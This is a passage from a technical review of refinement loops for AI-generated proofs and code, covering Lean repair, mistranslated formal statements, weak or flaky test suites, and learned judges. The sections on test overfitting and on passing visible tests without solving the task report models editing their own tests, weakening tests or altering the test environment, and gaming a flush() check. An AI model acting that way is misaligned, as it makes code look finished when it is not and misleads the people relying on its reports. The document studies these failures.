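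Deng and colleagues object to comparing mean times because theorems that time out inflate the mean. When they gave each theorem the same time limit with and without repair, allowing one repair raised the solve rate at every K, except at very tight limits of around 50 seconds. This is good evidence for turning repair on at a given K, but it doesn't show whether a larger K would be a better use of the extra time, and they didn't test any K above 8. The answer also depends on the models, since each repair here called a much heavier model than the one proposing tactics.

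With K = 8 and one repair, the program solved 83 theorems that it had missed without repair, but failed on 6 that it had solved. In these 6 cases, the checker gave no wrong verdicts and repair broke no correct proofs. The repair attempts used time that the search would otherwise have spent on the route that led to a proof. An exact checker ensures that a loop keeps any proof it finds, but with a fixed time limit, more revision can stop it from finding one.

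The errors help explain why later repairs add so little. In the run with K = 8 and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 6.2% of them into legal steps. It succeeded on 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress but only 1.8% of those with a type mismatch. A type mismatch often means that the proof needs a different approach, which a local edit can't supply. The run produced 5,543 repaired tactics but a net gain of only 77 theorems, so even a successful repair usually didn't lead to a new proof.

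### Training a model on error messages

The repair model in that experiment came from *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), by Wang, Chess and colleagues. Public collections of Lean proofs contain few failed attempts, so they made their own by altering 39,492 correct proofs, for example by swapping a lemma for a similar one, replacing a tactic, or having a language model rewrite a line. They kept the versions that Lean rejected. The resulting dataset, APRIL, has about 260,000 broken proofs, each with its error message, proof state and correct version.

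Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, repaired 1.1% of the test proofs in one attempt before training and 27.4% after. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised prover eight times its size, repaired 26.8% under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B only to repair proofs, not to explain the errors as well, and it repaired 31.2%.

The low starting point shows that a correct error message isn't enough if the reviser can't interpret it. In a further test, DeepSeek, another general model, repaired 4% of broken proofs when given the untrained Qwen model's explanations of the errors, and 29% when given the trained model's. Repair is difficult partly because a wrongly chosen lemma may cause an error much later in the proof, so the reported line isn't always the one to change.

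The rate in real loops is probably lower than 31.2%, because every broken proof in APRIL is a damaged copy of a correct one, so a nearby repair always exists. In Deng and colleagues' search, the same model made only 6.2% of rejected tactics legal, although making one step legal should be easier than completing a proof. Many of those tactics may have had no nearby repair.

### Revising whole proofs

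Other systems write a complete proof, compile it and revise the whole text. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro for up to 32 turns. In the basic version, each prompt contains the problem, the latest proof and Lean's error message. This version solved 69 of 210 problems within 8 turns, 83 within 16 and 94 within 32.

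These totals imply an average fix rate of about 4.9% per turn over the first 8 turns, 1.3% over the next 8 and 0.6% over the last 16. If the first rate had held, the loop would have solved about 167 problems. We would expect this decline if easier problems are solved first, but the model also tended to repeat the same or similar failed proofs. Deng and colleagues mention similar diminishing returns for AxProverBase, a simple agent that refines its proofs over many rounds.

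Extra information helped more than extra turns. Xu and colleagues built a tool that finds relevant lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, by following the dependencies between theorems. With it, the loop solved 106 problems in 8 turns, more than the basic loop solved in 32 turns. The table gives the results for FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems.

| Information given to the reviser | 8 turns | 16 turns | 32 turns |
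|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 35 | 42 | 47 |
| Error messages and a record of repeated failures | 33 | 45 | 52 |
| Error messages and retrieved lemmas | 53 | 69 | 71 |
| All three | 54 | 68 | 73 |

An error message can show that a step doesn't follow, but generally not which theorem would justify it. The record of repeated failures had a smaller effect. Across all 210 problems, adding it to the loop with retrieved lemmas changed the total from 143 to 142.

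None of these runs shows that revising beats starting again, because Xu and colleagues didn't include a loop that made 32 fresh attempts.

### When the formal statement is wrong

So far the theorem has been fixed and the model has only had to prove it. If the model also translates the theorem into Lean, it may write a statement that is too weak, like the median specification that a wrong function satisfied. In an example from Mickus and Petkevičius, an inequality holds for all non-negative numbers, but its Lean version covers only numbers of at least 1.

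A bad translation can also be impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. The statement compiles, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A loop would keep revising its proof until it ran out of budget, because the checker would correctly reject every attempt.

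In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations of 227 university textbook statements into Lean go wrong. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and revise its translations using Lean's feedback. Its translations compiled for 198 statements (87.2%). Two model judges accepted only 131 of these as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the other 67, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

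Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning. Changing a statement until it compiles is easier than finding the correct way to express it, and the compiler accepts both. If 27% of the statements are wrong and they are as easy to prove as the others, at most 73% of the proofs accepted in a later proof loop establish what the user meant, however long the loop runs. The true figure could be lower, because weakened statements are often easier to prove, or higher, because false ones can't be proved.

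Newer models do much better on the same textbook statements. A review of 54 rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewing models, which calls for some caution, but the improvement over the older agent is too large to dismiss.

Results from longer texts are mixed. A human expert compared theorem statements from *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks and papers, with the originals and found none that needed changing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a manual audit that found faults in three of seven translated results. One had a `sorry` in its central definition, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and one made the central event and probability measure trivial. Seven results are too few to give a reliable error rate, but a compiler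 won't catch these kinds of faults.

A count of proved theorems can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten goals in a project on fast multiplication. The project's platform marked five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 lemmas that passed the kernel. A loop scored by accepted lemmas would have counted them as progress, but they did not advance the theorem the model was meant to prove.

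Using a model to check the translation reintroduces the errors of a learned judge. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an evaluation in which Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 17.9% of the cases where it judged that a result had been formalised, because the Lean statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalised. Such judges may still help find statements that a person should read.

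### The OpenAI manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This fits the idea that formal checking prevents such mistakes, but it's weak evidence. Even if Lean code made no difference, three papers would all lack it by chance about 17% of the time. All three were also withdrawn over the same sign error, so they are closer to one observation than three.

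A paper can have Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that it did.

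Even a correct formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to OpenAI's proof in ordinary mathematical language. If the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the Lean proof can still establish it. But it would give no assurance that the written argument works, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from that argument or build on it.

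The amount of code someone must read to check a theorem's statement varies enormously. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that an auditor needs to check the final statement and the definitions it uses, but not the lemmas used only in the proof, since the kernel has checked those. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, the relevant definitions take up around 5,600 lines, according to Xena. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that the code correctly defines the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification.

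Fermat's Last Theorem is a much easier case. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise a proof over eleven days, and people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. As The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports, a comparison tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, out of about 13 million in the full proof.

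## Test suites as feedback

Most software has no formal specification to prove it against, so coding loops usually get their feedback from tests. A test gives an exact result, but only for the input it runs.

### How a wrong program passes

If a suite's expected values are right and it always runs properly, it never rejects a correct program, so all its errors are false accepts. Their rate depends on how many inputs a fault affects. If a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs and the suite draws n inputs at random, the program passes with probability

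(1 − ε)^n

A program that is wrong on half its inputs passes all of ten randomly chosen tests 0.1% of the time, and one that is wrong on 1% of its inputs passes them all 90% of the time. Developers choose test inputs deliberately, which catches more faults if they think of the cases where the program goes wrong.

One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a model's solution that wrongly converts the numbers to integers. A minimal program with this fault is:

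```python
def get_positive(xs):
    return [int(x) for x in xs if int(x) > 0]
```

One model's solution to a HumanEval problem about returning the positive numbers in a list passed the original tests because they used only integers. It correctly returns [2, 5, 6] for [-1, 2, -4, 5, 6], but for [0.5, 2.7, -1] it returns [2] instead of [0.5, 2.7]. The solution failed on HumanEval+, an extended suite that also includes decimals.

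Developers often judge a suite by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. This is unrelated to coverage in the sense of having at least one correct draft. A test with a single list of integers runs every line of the function above, so full code coverage doesn't rule out a fault. Low code coverage is more informative, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it doesn't run.

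### False rejects from strict and flaky tests

Real suites also reject correct programs. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a coding agent a software repository and a report of a bug or missing feature. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and tests from the developers' fix determine whether the patch counts as correct. OpenAI had 93 annotators screen 1,699 tasks to build a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests, according to *RoboBugBench* (2026), and OpenAI kept 500.

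The screening missed many over-strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends moving to another benchmark, partly for this reason. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. These faulty tests explain a growing share of failures as models improve, because better models fail fewer of the tasks with fair tests.

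Typically, the test depends on a detail missing from the task description. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a task where two agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference patch removes the suffix. They revised this benchmark, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, by repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. The main defect was an unstated requirement in 141 tasks, a contradiction between instruction and test in 15, and a fault in the grading setup or environment in 247. Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34.

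These counts don't show that false rejects outnumber false accepts. A task could be among the 247 because its grading files changed, even if no correct patch had ever failed. The automated audit also looked for untested behaviour by reading the tests, without running wrong patches against them. But the repairs seem to have removed most false rejects. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, so the revised tests wrongly reject its patches on at most 0.6%.

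A flaky test can give different results for the same code, for example because of timing or a busy machine. *RoboDx* (2026), which tests repairs to robot software, reran 21 repairs that had failed regression tests (tests that existing features still work). The second run was at lower machine load, and 19 of the repairs passed. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, ran the reference solutions for 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE three times, and the verdicts changed between runs for 3 of them.

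Rerunning the suite can expose a flaky failure before the reviser starts changing correct code, but it doesn't help with an over-strict test, which rejects the same correct patch every time.

### A ceiling on resampling

Researchers in automated program repair had trouble with weak tests long before language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching a larger space of patches could make a repair tool find fewer correct ones, because it stopped at a wrong patch that passed before reaching a correct one.

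Stroebl and colleagues first clearly stated the corresponding limit for language models. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, used the original tests as the judge, and counted a program as correct if it passed HumanEval+. A system that samples until a program passes can't exceed the precision ceiling, which is the share of passing programs that are correct. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some of these were below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o with these tests however many programs they sampled. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

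They also asked how many attempts a system should make if computing is free but wrong programs do harm. A correct program earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and finding nothing that passes earns 0. If a share q of passing programs is correct, accepting one is worthwhile on average only when

q > c / (1 + c)

For c = 4, at least 80% of the accepted programs must be correct to break even. At this value of c, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted.

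The best number of attempts is finite because easy tasks usually pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The tests accept every correct program and one wrong program in ten, so 99% of passing programs are correct on easy tasks but only 9% on hard ones. If an accepted correct program scores 1 and an accepted wrong one scores −c, with c = 4, one attempt per task scores 0.24 on average. Allowing a second attempt when the first fails lowers the average to 0.10, because about half of the extra accepted programs are wrong answers to hard tasks.

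The best number of attempts varies widely. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so making many more attempts was worthwhile when errors did little harm. When errors are harmful enough, it is best to make no attempts at all.

### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Iyengar reanalysed these HumanEval samples in October 2026 and measured the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. The rate rose with model accuracy across 17 models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks.

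This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives from weaker models. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many correct programs a model writes. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass the tests (f = 31%). Out of 1,000 programs, 100 are wrong and 31 of those pass, so about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. A weak model that is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5% writes 900 wrong programs, of which about 14 pass, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

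The most likely reason for the rise in f is that stronger models make smaller mistakes. A weak model may misread the task or write code that crashes, and almost any test will catch that. A strong model's wrong program may fail only on an empty list or a decimal, so ε is small and a short suite will probably miss the error. When Stroebl and colleagues inspected ten wrong programs that had passed, they found logical errors, missed edge cases and code that was too slow on large inputs.

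Task selection may contribute too. Strong models solve most HumanEval tasks, so their few wrong programs come disproportionately from tasks with awkward edge cases, which the original tests are also more likely to omit. Some of those cases are ambiguous; in one task, some programs were counted as wrong because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. The correlation alone can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a false-accept rate measured with one model will probably underestimate the rate for a stronger model on the same tests.

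### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench

A patch can be incomplete in more ways in a large repository. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, describe a task that changes how `escape()`, a function in the web framework Django, formats text. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that formatting, so a complete fix changes both. The coding agent Trae changed only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests checked only that function's direct output. In another Django task, described in *SWE-ABS* (2026), the tests used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches passed despite leaving out a required conversion to a string.

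To find out how common such gaps are, Li and colleagues made small changes to the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified and ran the tests on the results. At least one altered version passed on 77% of tasks. This measures gaps in the tests, not the false-accept rate for patches that agents write, and some of the alterations may be harmless. They also produced validated tests that caught altered versions on 211 of the 500 tasks. Adding those tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

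Even carefully written tests leave gaps. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to accept any working implementation. *Veritas* reports that on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still received full marks after one block of its changes was deleted.

Four other studies applied a stricter check to patches that had already passed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) sent repairs of short programs to the online judge of LeetCode, a programming-practice site. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests instead of only those the benchmark uses. *SWE-ABS* generated new tests for code and behaviour that the existing tests missed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench repositories reviewed patches as they would in their ordinary work.

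| Source | Passing patches | Stricter check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 program repairs | LeetCode's hidden tests | 1.9% |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 on SWE-bench Verified | All developer tests | 7.8% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 on SWE-bench Verified | Added tests | 19.8% |
| METR | Patches by five models on SWE-bench Verified | Review by maintainers | About half |

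The low figure for program repairs is plausible because short programs with well-defined inputs are easier to test than changes to a repository. The figures further down the table are higher partly because of what the checks require. Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that projects had merged. METR's figure of about half already adjusts for this acceptance rate. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to respond to the reviews. So METR's result is better evidence about whether a patch is ready to use than about whether it works.

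Added tests can also be too strict. Before its main experiment, *SWE-ABS* found new tests tied to the reference patch's particular behaviour on 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only reduce the number accepted. This lowers the false-accept rate if the new tests are valid and raises the false-reject rate if they aren't.

The 877 patches also show that different behaviour isn't always an error. Generated tests found that 260 of them, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference patch, and Li and colleagues cite this as the share that is incorrect. But the study's researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 unclear. If that sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are definitely wrong. The developers' full tests caught another 23 patches outside that group, which would bring the total to about 11% of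 the passing patches, with roughly another 20% unclear.

### Tests that a model writes

An agent can't see a benchmark's hidden tests while it works, and most real bug reports come without a test. Many refinement loops therefore have a model write a test from the report. Usually, the test must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

Distinguishing the old code from the reference fix is much too weak a requirement for a test that has to judge many different patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs generated tests against an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, as labelled by the official tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that the best configuration distinguished the old code from the reference fix on 59% of tasks but classified all the sampled patches correctly on only 9%. The second measure is strict, since one mistake among more than a hundred patches counts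 as failure.

Generated tests can still be useful for filtering. In another experiment that Wu, Feng and colleagues review, 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's tests, but the filter discarded 80% of the correct patches. A loop that sent the rejected patches back for revision would risk breaking many correct drafts.

### What a failing test gives the reviser

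A failed test gives the reviser a counterexample, which is more specific than a bare rejection. But it rarely identifies the faulty line, and it covers only one case of the required behaviour.

Whether to revise or start again depends on cost. Suppose a fresh sample is correct with probability p, and one revision costs as much as k fresh samples because its prompt includes the old code and test output. Revision is the better use of the budget only if its fix rate satisfies

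a > 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 and k = 1.5, the fix rate must exceed 14.6%. Here p is the success rate on tasks where the first draft failed, which is usually lower than the average across all tasks. In the Lean experiments on single tactics, extra samples did at least as well as repair at similar running times.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how much revision helped on repository tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 tasks. On 220 tasks the patch failed the test, and the model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch, the test or both. In 22 of these tasks the patch eventually passed the model's test, but only 8 of those patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests. One of the 8 had been correct before revision, and on two other tasks revision turned a correct patch into a wrong one, so the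 net gain was five tasks.

The 198 tasks that never passed would have used almost 3,000 rounds if each ran to the limit. Ahmed and colleagues didn't spend the same budget on fresh patches, so their experiment can't show which approach is better. But refinement fixed so few tasks that fresh sampling wouldn't need a high success rate to match it. Newer models may well have higher fix rates.

The experiments also varied how much the reviser could see. The full prompt included both the test and a diagnosis, such as the line that probably contained the bug.

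| Information given to the reviser | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: newly passing | Correct by hidden tests | GPT-4o: newly passing | Correct by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and diagnosis | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Diagnosis without the test | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Across both models, the full information produced 44 newly passing patches, 17 of them correct. A pass or fail result alone produced 30, 11 of them correct. More detailed feedback gave more correct patches and more wrong ones, while the share that was correct stayed just under 40%. The numbers are small, but they give little support to the idea that hiding the test prevents bad repairs.

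### Passing the visible tests without solving the task

Of Claude's first patches that passed the model-written test, 21.8% failed the hidden tests, compared with 64% of the patches that passed only after revision. For GPT-4o, the figures were 33% and 59%. Ahmed and colleagues call such failures test overfitting, meaning the code satisfies the tests available to the model but not the wider requirement.

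Revision may not have caused the whole increase. The loop worked only on tasks where the first patch had failed, and these are probably harder. Some of the generated tests were also wrong or too narrow, and in 4 of Claude's 22 cases the model changed the test, either along with the code or instead of it. Still, anyone who assumed late passes were as reliable as early ones would badly overestimate what the loop achieved.

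One of their examples concerns a Django field that stores data in JSON, a standard text format. The admin page showed `{'foo': 'bar'}` where it should have shown `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only that value. After the first patch failed, the model wrote one that converts the value to JSON and shows the field as empty if the conversion fails. The revised patch passed the generated test but failed the hidden test, which also checked that Django displays a value that isn't valid JSON in ordinary Python notation.

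A patch can also pass a test without fixing the behavior the test is meant to check. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) describes a task where calling `flush()` on a Django output object should force the underlying output to send any waiting text. A Qwen model left `flush()` ineffective and made every `write()` force the output instead. The official test writes, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks whether the underlying output was ever flushed. The patch passed because the writes had flushed it. Gao's stricter test clears the record of earlier flushes just before calling `flush()`, and the patch fails. The patch also crashes on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which worked before the change.

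Better tests reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it. When Ahmed and colleagues let the reviser see the benchmark's own tests for the new behaviour, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still failed regression tests. A loop can catch these failures by running the old tests as well as the new ones, although some old tests may need to change with the requested behaviour.

More rarely, an agent gets a pass by interfering with the test process, for example by weakening a test or altering the environment in which the tests run. *TensorBench* (2026) lets agents write some of the tests that grade them. For five of the seven agents, model judges classed at most 1.5% of runs as adversarial. For the other two, the paper treats the measured pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% as upper bounds on what they solved. The original SWE-Bench Pro graded patches in the environment the agent had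 just used. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's patch into a fresh environment and restore the test files before grading. This blocks changes made outside the patch, but a wrong patch can still pass the tests.

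## Learned judges and the pattern of their errors

An exact checker can't run essays, plans or proofs written in ordinary prose, so loops that revise them usually rely on a learned judge. Most evidence about learned judges comes from code, puzzles and maths problems, because researchers can check whether the verdicts on those are correct.

### Three kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess a draft. It needs no training, but its error rates depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen3 model several prompts for judging competition proofs that people had graded. With a general prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct.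 A stricter prompt raised that 18% to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs. These figures imply that it accepted about one-seventh as many incorrect proofs with the stricter prompt.

A reward model is trained on examples of better and worse answers, and it returns a number instead of a written assessment. Someone must choose a threshold to turn that number into a verdict.

A trained reasoning verifier writes an analysis of the draft before giving a verdict, and its training rewards verdicts that match known labels. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3 this way on about 3,000 labelled proofs. With one prompt, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of the correct proofs. Training also removed most of the difference in results between prompts.

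The judge may not have become much better at mathematics, though. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested it on 19 hard problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a change within the noise. But the share of solutions with right answers that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. They suspect that it had mainly learned to reject solutions for faults of style, such as missing justifications. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a right answer can rest on a flawed argument.

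A judge can easily score well on a benchmark without following the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time on one test set, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes.

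### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A judge that returns a score has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-accept rate, 1 − r, against the false-accept rate f as the threshold moves. If the threshold is so low that every draft passes, both rates are 1. Raising it moves the judge down the curve towards the origin, where nothing passes. An uninformative judge accepts correct and wrong drafts equally often, so its curve is the diagonal.

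Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what the curve implies for two ways of using fresh samples. One is to draw samples until a score clears the threshold. The other, called best-of-N, is to draw N samples and return the one with the highest score. For a single question, the accuracy of both depends only on the curve and on p, the probability that a sample is correct. Best-of-two has accuracy

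p + p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1)

where AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct draft above a random wrong one. With very many samples, both methods approach

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

where s is the slope of the curve at the origin. The area takes in every threshold, but the slope depends only on the strictest ones. With hundreds of samples, the judge's choice comes from the very top of the score range, so the only thing that matters is how correct and wrong drafts compare there. If some correct drafts score above every wrong one, accuracy tends to 1.

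For a judge that outputs only yes or no, 2 × AUC − 1 is the discrimination J, and the slope is (1 − r)/f. Two measurements collected in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) show how much the difference between J and the slope can matter. A language-model verifier had f = 0.336 and r = 0.162 on MATH-500. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM had f = 0.020 and r = 0.392 on other data. Their J values are similar (0.50 and 0.59). The table gives the accuracy that the formulas predict for a model that is right 20% of the time. The last row uses the loop that rechecks every draft in every round, with a fix rate of 0.3 and a break rate of 0.1.

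| Use of the judge | Language-model verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two samples | 28% | 29% |
| Very many samples | 38% | 88% |
| Rechecking and revising, long run | 92% | 88% |

The two judges perform about the same with two samples and very differently with many. Their ranking reverses in the revision loop, because the long-run odds there depend on (1 − f)/r, and the reward model sends 39% of correct drafts back for revision, which can break them. The table doesn't compare the judges fairly, since the reward model was tested on artificially corrupted answers that may have been easier to reject. It does show that the best judge for filtering samples can be a poor choice for a revision loop.

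This also means a small trial can't predict a large run. Dorner and colleagues proved that either method's accuracy at small budgets is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if the curve is concave, meaning it flattens steadily as f rises, accuracy could stall or continue to 100%. They tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every judge up to three samples and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge performed equally well at low budgets but diverged at higher ones.

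The best threshold also depends on how many patches the agent can try per task. Iyengar analysed a coding agent whose patches went through a language-model judge. With one patch per task, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient threshold worked best with two patches, and a stricter one with four or more.

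### Which way judges lean

Most judges in recent tests err towards accepting. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, false accepts made up 60–65% of the top three judges' errors.

Newer and larger models still lean this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports runs that paired Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on ARC, a set of grid puzzles. The critic endorsed a wrong answer in 20.2% of 119 cases and objected to a correct one in 1.7%. Given how many answers were wrong, f was about 0.51 and r about 0.03. At least 89% of false accepts on these puzzles occurred because the judge adopted the proposed rule and reran the proposer's own examples without checking the rule against the grid that the proposer hadn't used.

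Judges sometimes make errors because they are given too little evidence. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 90% accuracy on its main test. On OSWorld, an outside benchmark, 88% of judging errors were false accepts. Once a run went past 16 steps, the false-accept rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The judge was given only the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that a long task was completed.

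Part of the lean toward accepting answers may come from errors in the labels. Studies of maths judges often label answers by using a program to compare them with a reference, and the program can reject a correct answer written in unfamiliar notation. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the answers that GPT-5.5 accepted and a strict symbolic checker rejected. In about 68% of these cases, either the checker couldn't parse or match a correct answer, or the reference was defective. GPT-5.5's apparent false-accept rate was therefore about three times its true rate. The correction is probably smaller for weak judges, and it doesn't apply to the grid puzzles, where comparing two grids is straightforward.

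### Shared errors and voting

The eight judges in Iyengar's data share many of their mistakes. A majority vote would remove most of these mistakes if they were independent. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepts 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. If errors were independent at that rate, at least six of the eight judges would accept a wrong answer about 15% of the time, but they actually do so a third of the time. The judges graded answers written by Llama 3.1 70B, and their verdicts come from Weaver, a 2025 project on combining weak verifiers, so neither the judges nor the answers represent current models.

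Each answer has an acceptance probability q, the chance that one call to a random judge accepts it. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it. Voting therefore amplifies the verdict most judges would give, even when it is a shared error.

As before, voting lowers the precision ceiling only when it multiplies false accepts by more than true accepts. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers each have a 0.75 probability of being accepted on any call, and the rest have a 0.05 probability. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a vote over unlimited calls accepts 60%. Suppose the judge accepts only the same 90% of correct answers on every call. Voting then leaves true accepts unchanged, and with p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call accepts any given correct answer with probability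 0.6, a vote over unlimited calls accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in false accepts.

On MATH-500, using nine votes instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of questions, but the average ceiling barely changed, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, nine votes reduced false accepts and also raised true accepts by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

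Average error rates alone did not predict the size of these gains. With rates pooled over all GPQA questions, Iyengar's model forecast a gain of 10 points at 64 samples, about twice the actual gain. The forecast was too high because judges are more lenient on some questions than others. When it used each question's own verdicts, it was within 0.2 points. The best selection method also differed between the two benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest combined Weaver score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

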